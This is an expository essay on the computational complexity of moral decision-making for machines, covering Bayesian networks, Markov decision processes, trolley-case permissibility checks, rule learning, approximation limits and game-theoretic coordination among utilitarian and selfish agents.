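A real machine has no oracle and must predict outcomes from incomplete evidence. A common tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Each event in the network has a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. Stenseke's example has eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is a public holiday, whether it is raining, whether the operators at a railway station are stressed, whether a trolley has run away and whether someone pulls a lever. Listing the probability of every combination would take 255 numbers. The network needs only 22, because few variables have more than two direct causes.

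A network small enough to store may still take too long to use. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that finding exact probabilities is NP-hard for networks in general. But if the events form a chain, each causing the next, the machine can work along it one event at a time. For n events with v possible values each, the time grows in proportion to nv².

Computing a probability in a network of events can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle. Suppose a puzzle has 50 yes-or-no variables, each set by a coin toss. Each requirement of the puzzle is an event that depends on some of the tosses, and a final event occurs if and only if all the requirements hold. The probability of the final event is then above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A machine that could compute this probability quickly could therefore quickly solve satisfiability, the problem of whether some assignment of yes and no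 meets a list of logical requirements. Satisfiability was the first problem proved NP-complete.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that even approximate probabilities in Bayesian networks are NP-hard to compute in general. But a consequentialist machine can still estimate the probability that someone will die as a result of an act if it knows the present state and can simulate the act's effects. It can run the simulation 10,000 times and count the runs in which someone dies. Its estimate will typically be within half a percentage point of the simulation's true probability, however large the network is.

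It is harder to reason backwards from unusual evidence, such as an odd smell, to its hidden causes. Simulation also works badly for very small probabilities. A one-in-a-million disaster has about a 99% chance of never appearing in 10,000 runs, and if it doesn't appear, a machine that relies on those runs will treat it as impossible.

Designers can also simplify a network until exact calculation is fast, for instance by removing arrows until it nearly forms a tree. Stenseke objects that the simplified network may get the causes wrong. Suppose heavy rain tends to block a road and flood a cellar. If the network has no arrow from rain to the cellar, the machine will underestimate the chance that both happen on the same night, which is when the people in the cellar most need an ambulance.

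### Deciding step by step

A machine that faces a long series of choices may still have an easy problem. If its designers can list every state of a Markov decision process (MDP), linear programming finds the best policy in polynomial time. The method looks for a number V(s) for each state s that makes the sum of all the V(s) as small as possible while satisfying

V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

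for every state s and action a. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s. The solution gives the highest expected discounted reward that the machine can get from each state, and an action is best in a state if the two sides are equal. With 1,000 states and ten actions, there are 1,000 unknowns and 10,000 inequalities, which standard software can handle.

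Few realistic problems come as a list of states. A building with 40 doors, each open or closed, has about 1.1 trillion states, although a page of text can describe it. Michael Littman showed in 1997 that finding the best policy from such a compact description can take exponential time, and this result doesn't depend on whether P = NP. Finite MDPs are intractable only when they are described in certain ways, although Stenseke calls them generally intractable.

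Partial observation makes the problem harder. A plan for a partially observable MDP (POMDP) must specify an action for every series of signals the machine might receive. If each step brings one of two signals, a 20-step plan must cover about a million series. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is limited. Their paper also contains the polynomial-time result for fully observed MDPs. Omid Madani and colleagues proved in 2003 that finding the best plan is undecidable for POMDPs that run forever.

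A discount factor makes an endless future easier to handle. With a factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the total reward can reach 100, but all the steps after the first 1,000 add at most 0.0043 to it. A machine can therefore ignore those later steps and still earn almost as much as the best policy would, though the remaining 1,000-step problem may be intractable. A designer who refuses to discount future people's welfare can't cut off the later steps this way.

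### The trolley as a planning problem

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel work out how hard it is to check a given plan against each of six moral principles. They describe a situation by its variables, the acts open to the agent, events that happen by themselves at fixed times, a starting state and a goal. Every act and every possible fact has a numerical moral value. The utility of a plan is the sum of the values of the facts that hold at the end.

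In their version of the classic trolley case, the variables are the positions of the lever and the trolley, whether the five people on one track are alive, and whether the one person on the other track is alive. The agent can pull the lever or do nothing. The trolley then moves onto one of the tracks and hits whoever is there. The five people count as 5 if alive and −5 if dead, and the one person as 1 or −1. Pulling the lever gives a total of 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4.

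In the footbridge case, the agent can push a large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. The totals are again 4 and −4. But pushing the man has a value of −1 as an act, while pulling the lever has a value of 0.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Pull the lever | Push the man | Cost of checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | none of its acts is bad in itself | Yes | No | Polynomial |
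| Utilitarianism | no reachable outcome has a higher total | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | skipping some of its acts would not have prevented any harm that results | No | No | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's rule | no other plan would have prevented any harm that results | No | No | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | no harm that results is a means to the goal | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |
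| Double effect | it passes the first and fifth tests, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, and the total is above zero | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |

Asimov's rule is named after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose first law of robotics forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. The rule forbids every available choice in both cases, because each one leaves somebody dead whom another choice would have saved.

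The result of the double-effect test depends on which outcome the designers score as 0. If they scored each survival at 0 and each death at −1, pulling the lever would total −1 and fail the test. A utilitarian machine would still pull the lever, because −1 is better than the −5 for doing nothing.

Checking for harm takes a lot of computation because several acts can cause it together. Suppose a robot opens two valves, either of which would flood a cellar on its own. The robot can prevent the flood only by skipping both acts. The check must therefore consider every subset of the plan's acts, and a 30-step plan has more than a billion subsets. Lindner and colleagues show that one can write any satisfiability problem as a plan of this kind, so no method can check every plan in polynomial time unless P = NP.

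### Why checking for the best outcome costs more

The proof for utilitarianism begins with an ordinary planning problem: whether any sequence of actions leads from a starting state to a goal. This problem is known to be PSPACE-complete. Lindner and colleagues add two switches, each worth 1 when on, and give everything else a value of 0. The agent can turn on the first switch at any time, but the second only after reaching the goal.

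The plan of turning on the first switch and stopping has a total of 1. A utilitarian may permit it only if no reachable outcome has a total of 2, and such an outcome exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A machine that could quickly judge this one-step plan could therefore quickly decide whether any given planning puzzle has a solution.

The problem is in PSPACE because an algorithm can search for a better outcome while storing little more than the current state. It may not be in NP or co-NP because the shortest solution can be extremely long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, moving 30 discs takes more than a billion moves, so the full list of moves would be too long to serve as short evidence that a solution exists.

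Utilitarian checking takes less computation if the machine considers only alternatives of at most 20 steps, or any other limit that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. A robot with an hour of battery life already has such a limit. Any better plan within the limit is short enough to serve as evidence against the plan under review, so the check falls into co-NP, like the check for avoidable harm.

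Checking a plan against the utilitarian principle and checking it against Asimov's rule are both PSPACE-complete, and both require comparing the plan with everything else the agent could have done. The addition of utilities isn't the source of the difficulty, since Asimov's rule involves none. Deontological checking takes little computation in this model because the designers have already entered the value of each act, so the machine only has to look for a negative number.

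Lindner and colleagues consider only how much computation it takes to check a plan. A deontological robot also has to find one, unless it is allowed to do nothing. If it must save the five people without doing anything forbidden, finding a plan is ordinary planning with some acts removed, which is also PSPACE-complete.

### Do rules save computation?

Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, came to a different conclusion about deontology. He found that deontology and consequentialism fall into equivalent complexity classes, and that hedonism takes less computation than either. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, report that deontology and consequentialism both need exponential time in Reynolds's analysis. They consider his findings to conflict with those of Lindner and colleagues.

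The conflict is only apparent, because a moral theory has no computational complexity until someone states it as a specific problem. If the value of each act is part of the input, deontology is easy to compute. But if the machine has to work out whether an act is forbidden, for instance by predicting what would happen if everybody did it, deontology may need as much prediction as consequentialism.

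Applying rules written in a formal logic can also take a lot of computation. Stenseke notes that many logics of obligation based on possible worlds lead to PSPACE-complete problems, and that part of one such logic is undecidable. A more restricted logic of obligation is tractable but can express fewer rules.

Stenseke and Balkenius also ran an experiment with ten simulated situations, each offering several acts with initially unknown values between −40 and 40. One program tried every act once, then compared all the recorded values for each choice. A second took the first act it found with a positive value. A third also tried every act once, but then stored a rule for each situation that specified the best act. Over 300 decisions, the second program was much faster than the first but chose worse acts. The third reached the same values as the first with a twentieth of the computation.

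The third program's advantage depends on the simple setting. The same ten situations recur unchanged, so a correct rule stays correct. The program also finds its rules by trying every act, including those worth −40, which no hospital would allow with patients. If situations were described by 40 yes-or-no features, there would be about a trillion of them, too many to give each its own rule.

A machine therefore needs rules that cover many situations, and someone has to find them. Stenseke gives a standard formula for how many examples are enough:

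(1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

Here |H| is the number of rules the learner considers, one of which must be correct. With this many random examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every rule that fits them all will be wrong in at most a fraction ε of new cases.

Suppose a rescue robot has to learn when to enter a building, and 20 yes-or-no features describe each case. If the right rule is a simple checklist, in which each feature must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter, there are 3²⁰ possible rules. About 500 examples are then enough for an error rate of 5% with 95% confidence. If the right answer can depend on the features in any way, the formula gives about 14.5 million examples. There are only about a million possible cases, so the designers could instead work out the answer for each one separately.

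Somebody also has to supply the right answer for every example, which requires the utilitarian calculation if the rules are to have a utilitarian justification. Even with enough examples, finding a rule that fits them can be NP-hard for some types of rule. A rule that takes almost no time to apply can therefore take a long time to find. The designers can do this work before the fire starts, so it doesn't delay the robot's decision.

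### What approximation buys

A machine that can't find the best plan may still find one that is nearly as good, and for a large family of problems we now know how close to the best it can be guaranteed to get. Suppose a relief agency must divide evacuees between two halls, each large enough for everyone. In 1,000 pairs of evacuees, one person would infect the other if they shared a hall, and each infection avoided adds 1 to total welfare. The best division separates 900 of these pairs, but finding the best division is NP-hard in general.

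Tossing a coin for each person separates about 500 pairs. Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method in 1995. It represents each person as an arrow that can point in any direction, and a computer can efficiently turn the arrows so that those of infectious pairs point as far apart as possible. The method then cuts the space in two at random and assigns the people on one side to one hall and the rest to the other. On average, this separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division, or 790 pairs here.

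The Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. It concerns networks in which every node needs a colour and each link has a rule by which the colour of one end determines the colour of the other. If some colouring satisfies all the rules, one can find it easily by trying each colour for a single node and following the rules from there. But Khot conjectured that if even a few rules conflict, it is NP-hard to tell networks where nearly all the rules can hold together from networks where hardly any can.

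*New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) describes how a group of papers got halfway to a proof and convinced one of the conjecture's most vocal doubters. An OpenAI model proved the whole conjecture in October 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse".

The consequences extend far beyond the evacuation problem. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra had shown that, if the conjecture is true, a standard method that generalizes the one with arrows gives the best possible guarantee for every problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible, where each constraint involves a limited number of choices. A utilitarian sum has this form if the machine makes many separate choices from short lists and each term depends on only two of them. For all such sums, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share of the best total than the standard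 method does, unless P = NP.

A guaranteed share of the best total can mean little in moral terms. The best division of the evacuees separates 900 pairs and leaves 100 infections, while a division that separates 790 pairs leaves 210. The second division is 88% as good as the best if the agency counts infections avoided, but more than twice as bad if it counts infections. If the agency counts infections, the conjecture implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within any fixed multiple of the minimum, unless P = NP. A promise to reach 88% of the best total therefore has a clear meaning only if the designers have a reason for putting zero where they did.

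For some problems, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best reward unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved efficiently. Stenseke's example is a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where the staff lose track of any child they aren't watching, who may then get into mischief. For general problems of this type, even telling whether the best policy earns more than zero reward is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. An efficient algorithm that guaranteed a fixed share of the best reward would answer that question.

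### Whether P equals NP is still open

Most of these results depend on P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved or disproved. In October 2026 OpenAI published a disproof, found by one of its models, of a stronger assumption called the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a version of satisfiability in which each requirement involves at most three variables, grows exponentially with the number of variables. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that OpenAI's paper describes an algorithm that counts the solutions exactly in subexponential time and polynomial memory. The proof checker Lean confirmed a slightly weaker time bound that still refutes the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Anthropic also announced its own disproof.

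A subexponential algorithm isn't necessarily polynomial, so the refutation doesn't settle whether P = NP, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* points out. For example, a running time of 2 to the power √n is subexponential but not polynomial. With 100 variables, it amounts to about a thousand steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for 2 to the power n, but with 10,000 variables it also takes about 10³⁰ steps.

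The refutation matters most for research that used the hypothesis to estimate how hard particular problems are. According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, the computer scientist Daniel Lokshtanov said it could affect about 50 of his papers. Lindner and colleagues' classifications don't rely on the hypothesis, so they remain correct. A running time such as 2^√n lies between polynomial and exponential, although Stenseke writes as if every intractable problem took at least exponential time.

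### Where the best choice is easy to find

Several common features of a problem make the utilitarian calculation tractable:

- There are few acts. With four acts, the machine can try all 64 ordered plans. The number of people affected can still be large, because it adds to the time only in proportion.
- The effects of acts add up. If each rescue mission saves the same number of people whatever other missions the robot flies, it can judge each mission separately. If its battery limits the total, finding the best set becomes NP-hard, but an efficient algorithm can get within 1% of the best.
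- Causes form a chain or a tree, or nearly so. The machine can then calculate exact probabilities one event at a time.
- The designers can list all the states of an MDP and the machine can observe which one it is in.
- Returns diminish. Suppose a city wants to place ten defibrillators so that as many homes as possible are close to one. Each new defibrillator adds less if others are already nearby. Choosing at each step the place that reaches the most new homes always covers at least 63% as many homes as the best arrangement, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless P = NP.

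These features have to match the real situation. If two rescue missions would both save the same family, their effects aren't additive, and a machine that assumes they are will count the family twice.

### Are perfect moral machines impossible?

Stenseke concludes from results like these that "perfect moral machines are impossible", assuming that P ≠ NP. He is right if a perfect machine is one that finds the best act in every possible case. He doesn't need the assumption, since the undecidable problems would remain even if P = NP. A machine that follows rules does no better by this standard, because no algorithm could find the best rule for every case either. When agents react to one another, choosing an act also requires the computation to find an equilibrium.

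But complexity results describe the worst cases of a class of problems, and a particular machine may never encounter them. The robot at the burning building, for example, has only two doors to choose from. Hospitals routinely find the best set of kidney exchanges among many patients and donors, although the general problem is NP-hard. Conversely, as Stenseke notes, an algorithm whose running time grows as n¹⁰⁰ is useless even though it counts as tractable.

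He also proposes the Moral Tractability Thesis, part of which is that a moral theory meant to guide an agent should set only problems the agent can solve. Utilitarians can accept this requirement for decision procedures and keep their criterion of rightness. They can then look for the procedure with the best expected results on the machine's actual hardware, including the effects of the time it takes.

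The best procedure may be impossible to find, but designers can compare a few candidates by simulation. Suppose one program takes a second to find a plan that saves 2.5 people on average, and another takes a minute to find one that would save 2.7 if the robot could act on it immediately. If a minute's delay reduces the number saved by 0.5 on average, the second program saves 2.2, so a utilitarian should install the first.

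## What game theory adds when several agents choose

A robot can simulate how a fire will spread because the fire doesn't react to the robot's plans, but another machine may react to them.

Suppose Ann and Ben each own a robot that waters a garden from a shared well. Each robot can either limit its pumping or pump without limit. The table gives Ann's welfare and then Ben's, on a common scale.

| | Ben's robot holds back | Ben's robot pumps |
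|---|---|---|
| Ann's robot holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann's robot pumps | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ann's robot serves only Ann, it pumps whatever Ben's robot does. Pumping gives her 5 instead of 3 if Ben's robot holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if Ben's robot pumps. The same is true for Ben's robot, so both pump and total welfare is 2, although it would have been 6 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Pumping by both is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

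Robots that maximise total welfare avoid this result. If Ben's robot holds back, the total is 6 when Ann's robot also holds back and 5 when it pumps. If Ben's robot pumps, the total is 5 when Ann's holds back and 2 when it pumps. Ann's robot therefore produces a higher total by holding back in both cases. The same is true of Ben's robot, so both hold back.

Ann does badly, though, if hers is the only utilitarian robot. Ben's robot pumps and hers still holds back, because a total of 5 is better than 2, so she gets nothing. Whatever Ben buys, Ann is better off with a selfish robot. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a similar free-rider problem with self-driving cars. People would do best collectively by widely adopting cars that minimise total casualties, but each buyer has an incentive to choose a different car.

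### Why a shared aim is not enough

Two rescue robots reach opposite sides of a burning building and can't communicate. Forcing a door takes both of them. If they meet at the east door they save ten people, if they meet at the west door they save eight, and if they go to different doors they save nobody. Suppose both go west. Either robot would have saved nobody by going east alone, so each did the best it could given what the other did. Each robot therefore did what act-utilitarianism requires, even though together they could have saved two more people.

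The philosopher Allan Gibbard studied cases of this kind, and Regan (1980) built a theory around them in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*. Regan shows that act-utilitarianism never rules out the best outcome. If a combination of acts has the highest possible total, nobody can raise the total by changing only their own act, so everyone satisfies act-utilitarianism. But everyone can also satisfy it in a worse combination, if nobody can raise the total by acting differently alone.

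The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that rational, well-meaning agents who knew this about each other would choose the best combination. Regan replies that it may be obvious that both should go east, but not because of act-utilitarianism. If one robot goes west for whatever reason, then under the theory the other should go west too.

Regan's argument concerns actual consequences, but a machine has to use expected ones. If a robot assigns probability p to the other going east, then going east saves 10p people on average and going west saves 8(1 − p), so east is better if p is above 4/9. If a robot has no idea what the other will do and so sets p at ½, it goes east, which gives Mackie's view some support. But if rescue teams in this city have always met at the west door, each robot will correctly predict that the other will go there, and together they will keep saving eight people instead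 of ten.

The best result can require two agents in the same position to act differently. In Regan's example, the outcome is worth 3 if both agents push a button, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. He uses it to answer the argument that identical robots in identical positions must do the same thing, and so will do whatever is best for both to do.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models had trouble coordinating their choices. Groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they divided their requests well between a resource called A and the alternative. Groups running on the model Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also saw a different number, and fell to 5.12 when all nine saw the same number. The overall share of requests to A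 was almost the same in these two conditions, so the improvement came from how the choices were spread within each group. Different numbers gave otherwise identical agents a basis for acting differently. They didn't help the model Haiku, which chose A in every condition.

The philosopher Peter Singer suggested another repair, which is to give each agent a share of the credit for what a group achieves. Regan tests it on a benefit of 110 units that needs at least 60 participants. If 99 people are already taking part, one more adds nothing, but her share of the credit would be 1.1 units. Under this rule, she should join even if she could produce 1 unit on her own. If the benefit is instead 50 units and 59 people are taking part, her joining would secure all 50 units. But her share would be only 0.83, less than the 1 unit she could produce alone, so under the rule she should stay away. Designers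 who reward each robot with an equal share of what the participating robots achieve would build in the same mistakes.

### Co-operating with whoever is co-operating

Regan wanted a theory whose followers, however many there are, always produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. He proves that no theory of the form "do the act which…" can guarantee this. His own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, therefore prescribes a procedure in which each agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to co-operate, and then does its part in the best plan for that group.

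Regan spends two difficult chapters and an appendix arguing that identifying the co-operators is not circular, even though Ann's willingness to co-operate may depend on whether she finds Ben willing, and vice versa. Identification is easier for machines than for people, because two robots from one manufacturer can carry proof that they run the same program, along with a rule for choosing between equally good plans. The procedure still takes time, and in a fire, a minute spent identifying partners could do more harm than going to the worse door. Regan leaves the procedure's side effects out when he judges whether his theory produces the best results.

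Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our Best*, criticises act-utilitarianism more generally for treating other people's choices as part of the world to which an agent reacts. Many of those people are also moral agents, and what they think they ought to do helps determine what they do. This criticism applies especially to a manufacturer that installs one program in a million robots. The manufacturer chooses what all of them will do, so it should compare the results of whole patterns of behaviour.

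### Equilibria and signals

When agents have different aims, a designer may want an outcome that all of them have reason to accept. Nash equilibrium is the usual test, but a game can have several equilibria, and all of them may be poor.

Suppose two rival firms send robots to a fire, and each robot can carry a heavy cutting tool or travel light. If both carry the tool, each firm gets a utility of 4. If only one does, its firm gets 2 and the other firm gets 5. If neither does, each firm gets 1. This game has three equilibria. In two of them, one robot carries the tool and the other travels light, for a total utility of 7. In the third, each robot carries the tool with a probability of 50%, and the expected total is 6.

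A signal can do better. A dispatcher picks one of three plans at random: both robots carry the tool, only the first does, or only the second does. The dispatcher tells each robot only its own part. A robot that hears "carry" knows there is a 50% chance that the other is carrying too, so it expects 3 for its firm whether it obeys or not. A robot that hears "travel light" gets 5 by obeying and would get 4 by disobeying. Neither can gain by disobeying, and the expected total is 7⅓. This is a correlated equilibrium, which *Prismal view of ethics* (Isufi, Poje and colleagues, 2022) describes as a generalisation of Nash equilibrium that emerges when there is a correlation device. The dispatcher is the correlation device here, and traffic lights work in a similar way.

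No correlated equilibrium of this game has a higher total. Two utilitarian robots would each carry the tool and reach a total of 8, but selfish robots can't sustain that, because each would do better by leaving its own tool behind.

### Bargaining over the result

If agents can make binding agreements, they can bargain. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that they should choose the option that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement.

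Suppose A and B must divide something, and a division x between 0 and 1 gives A a utility of 2x and B a utility of 1 − x. Without an agreement, both get 0. The sum of their utilities is 2x + 1 − x = 1 + x, which is highest at x = 1, where A gets 2 and B gets nothing. The product of their utilities is 2x(1 − x), which is highest at x = ½, where A gets 1 and B gets ½.

Nash derived the product from four conditions. The agreement must leave no way to make one party better off without harming the other. It must treat parties in the same position alike. It must not change if someone removes options that the parties wouldn't have chosen. And it must not depend on the scale of anyone's utilities, so Nash's rule doesn't require comparing one person's utilities with another's. If we multiply A's utilities by 100, every product is 100 times as large and x = ½ is still the best choice.

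A utilitarian can object that if the 2 in A's utility reflects a real difference in welfare, maximizing the Nash product yields a total welfare of 1.5 instead of 2. B can reply that it has no reason to sign an agreement that maximizes the sum. The Nash product is therefore more useful for getting rival owners to share a machine than for measuring the good the machine does.

It also gives more to an agent with more bargaining power. If A would get 0.5 without an agreement, the product becomes (2x − 0.5)(1 − x), and the x that maximizes it rises from 0.5 to 0.625. B gets less only because A now has a better alternative to agreeing.

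*Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), by R. B. Braithwaite, was one of the first uses of game theory in ethics. In its example, Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet in adjoining flats, and both can practise only during the same hour each evening. Each would most like to play alone, but Matthew prefers both playing at once to silence, while Luke prefers silence. Braithwaite's own bargaining method gave Matthew 26 evenings out of 43 and Luke 17. Rawls objected that Matthew gets more only because he can threaten to play over Luke, which has nothing to do with fairness. A hospital that bargained with patients in this way would favour those who could more easily wait.

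### What these solutions cost to compute

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and acts has an equilibrium if the players may choose at random, so the difficulty lies in finding one. Computer scientists place this problem in a class called PPAD, which can be explained with a vast network of one-way roads where each junction has at most one road in and one road out. A route that starts at a junction with a road out and no road in must end somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps. PPAD contains the search problems that we can turn into finding such an end.

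Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, recount how Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium in games with four or more players is PPAD-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. Two teams then extended the result to three players. The problem is also PPAD-complete for two players, though many people had expected it to be easier. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD-complete problems, though one must exist if P = NP. However, linear programming can find an equilibrium in polynomial time for two-player games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

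Someone who cares about total welfare wants the best equilibrium, and that is harder to find. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) shows how to turn any satisfiability puzzle into a game between two players with identical options. If the puzzle has a solution, the game has an equilibrium in which both players pick at random from the settings in that solution, and each expects a utility of 1. If the settings they pick leave some requirement of the puzzle unmet, a player can profit by naming that requirement, so the combination is not an equilibrium. The only other equilibrium, which always exists, is for both players to choose a safe option and get 0. It is therefore NP-hard to tell whether any equilibrium has a total utility of 2. It is also NP-hard to find an equilibrium guaranteed to have any fixed positive share of the best equilibrium's total, because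 any such share of 2 is more than 0.

Correlated equilibria are much easier to find when the game is given as a full table of payoffs. The unknowns are the probabilities of the combinations of acts, and each condition requires that a player who receives a given instruction can't gain by doing something else. The conditions and the expected total payoff are all linear, so linear programming finds the correlated equilibrium with the highest total in polynomial time. With two players and 100 acts each, there are 10,000 unknowns and 19,800 conditions. With 30 players and two acts each, however, the table has more than a billion combinations.

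Games played over several moves are usually described by a tree of possible moves, which can be far smaller than the table. According to *Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games* (2023), Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges proved in 2008 that finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest total utility is NP-hard for such games. This is true even for two players with identical utilities, such as two utilitarian robots, if the game includes chance events.

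Robots with a shared aim have an easy problem if they can see the whole table, since they need only find the entry with the highest total. The problem becomes hard when each robot sees different things. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) extend the POMDP to several agents that earn a common reward but act on separate observations. They prove that finding the best joint plan for a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. NEXP is like NP, except that the evidence for a "yes" and the time needed to check it may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Because P and NEXP are known to differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this planning problem, whether or not P = NP.

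The proof works much like questioning two suspects in separate rooms. A huge square grid must be covered with tiles, and rules limit which tiles may be next to each other. Each agent is given a random position and must name a tile for it without knowing the other's position. If the positions are the same, the tiles must match, and if they are neighbours, the tiles must fit together. The agents can be sure of passing only if they have agreed beforehand on a correct tiling of the entire grid. Eighty coin tosses can pick two positions on a grid with about a trillion squares, so a short description of the problem can require an enormous plan.

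If the agents could instantly share everything they saw, they would face an ordinary POMDP, which is PSPACE-complete. But messages take time. In an example from Bernstein and colleagues, two robots pushing a box may do better to keep pushing than to stop and exchange messages.

### Betrayal and trust

Even a well-chosen equilibrium can leave out what one agent owes another. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the trust game. One player has $100 and may give up any part of it. The experimenter triples that amount and gives it to a second player, who may return any part of it. If both care only about money, the second player returns nothing, and the first, foreseeing this, gives nothing. Real people usually give money in both roles.

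Adding up the players' money doesn't explain why. If the first player gives up all $100, the total is $300 however the second player divides it, so a machine that maximises the total has no reason to return anything. It might share the money because an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. But many people also think keeping everything would be a betrayal. Conitzer and colleagues argue that adding concern for others to the payoffs before solving the game can't capture betrayal. Whether the second player betrays the first depends on what the first player did and what she could have had otherwise.

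An earlier method by Letchford, Conitzer and Jain therefore solves the game repeatedly. After each solution, it changes the second player's preferences so that he wants the first player to get at least what she could have got in that solution, provided he gets no less than he would have had. In the trust game, he comes to want to return at least what she gave. The method works only for two players who can both see everything that has happened.

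Conitzer and colleagues also want descriptions of games to include more morally relevant features. Suppose a runaway train will kill one person unless someone diverts it, which would kill a different person. A standard game tree treats the two choices alike. Labelling one act at each decision as "passive" would let a program distinguish killing from letting die. Other labels could record what people deserve for earlier conduct. To complement game-theoretic methods, they propose training a program on people's judgements of cases described by such features. The verdict of a game-theoretic method would be one of the features. These extensions let a program express moral distinctions, but somebody must still decide how much each one matters.

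In *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers accepts that a utility function could in principle include everyone's welfare, but objects that in practice it usually represents an agent's own reward. An agent that maximises its own reward exploits anyone who makes themselves vulnerable. People then stop trusting it and stop co-operating, so even the exploiter loses. Suppose four people each have $10 and can pay into a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally. Each dollar paid in returns 50 cents to the person who paid it and $2 to the group as a whole. Selfish players pay nothing and keep $10 each, but if all four paid in everything, each would get $20.

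Utilitarian players would all pay in, so Kuipers's example counts against selfish utility functions, not against adding up welfare. He objects to utilitarian robots partly because measures that include an act's effects on trust take a lot of computation, and a robot in traffic has little time. He recommends quick responses based on rules and remembered cases, with utilitarian analysis afterwards to check and improve them. In *Perspectives on Ethics of AI* (2020), he describes ethics as a set of beliefs that a society passes on to encourage interactions in which people gain overall.

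There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that utilitarians could trust one another. The legal philosopher D. H. Hodgson argued in 1967 that a promise between strict act-utilitarians would be worthless. Keeping a promise is useful if others expect it, but they should expect it only if the promiser already has a reason to keep the promise. This has the same structure as the choice of doors. If everyone keeps promises and relies on them, no one does better by stopping alone, but the same may be true of starting alone when nobody does either. Kuipers's social norms, such as driving on the right, can settle which of these patterns people follow.

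### Training agents on moral rewards

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) trained simple learning agents to play three games against each other, for 10,000 rounds at a time. A selfish agent's reward was its own payoff, and a utilitarian agent's was the sum of both players' payoffs. A rule-based agent lost 5 points whenever it defected (made the selfish move) against a player who had co-operated in the previous round. Other agents received rewards for equality or kindness.

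In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the utilitarian and rule-based agents learned to co-operate with each other every time, but a selfish opponent exploited both in every run. Co-operating with the selfish opponent was still the better choice by the utilitarian agent's own standard, because in this version of the game one-sided exploitation produced a total of 5 per round, against 4 if both defected. But the utilitarian agent's owner got 1 and the exploiter's owner got 4, so buyers would face the same temptation as Ann and Ben.

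The agent rewarded for equality produced less equality than the utilitarian and rule-based agents. It learned slowly, and two agents of this type ended up defecting against each other in half of the runs. Longer training led it towards co-operation.

Co-operating is the best act for a utilitarian in all three games, whatever the other player does. The study therefore shows that agents can learn to maximise a sum in easy cases, but doesn't test whether they can solve Regan's problem.

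In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), the same researchers trained a small language model on the prisoner's dilemma and then tested it on other games. The model trained to maximise the sum of both players' payoffs co-operated almost every time, even in a game where defecting produced the higher total. It had apparently learned to co-operate, which was best in training, rather than to maximise the sum. The model trained on the rule against betraying a co-operator followed its rule well in the new games. That rule is also easier to apply, because it requires remembering only the other player's last move, whereas the sum requires knowing both players' payoffs.

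### One agent for each user, or one for everybody

People increasingly delegate tasks to agents that interact with other people's agents. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams in which each agent served one user with a single coordinator that served all the users. They tested up to five recent language models in 77 scenarios, where users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for merging code. The teams produced worse results for the group than the coordinator did in all four settings.

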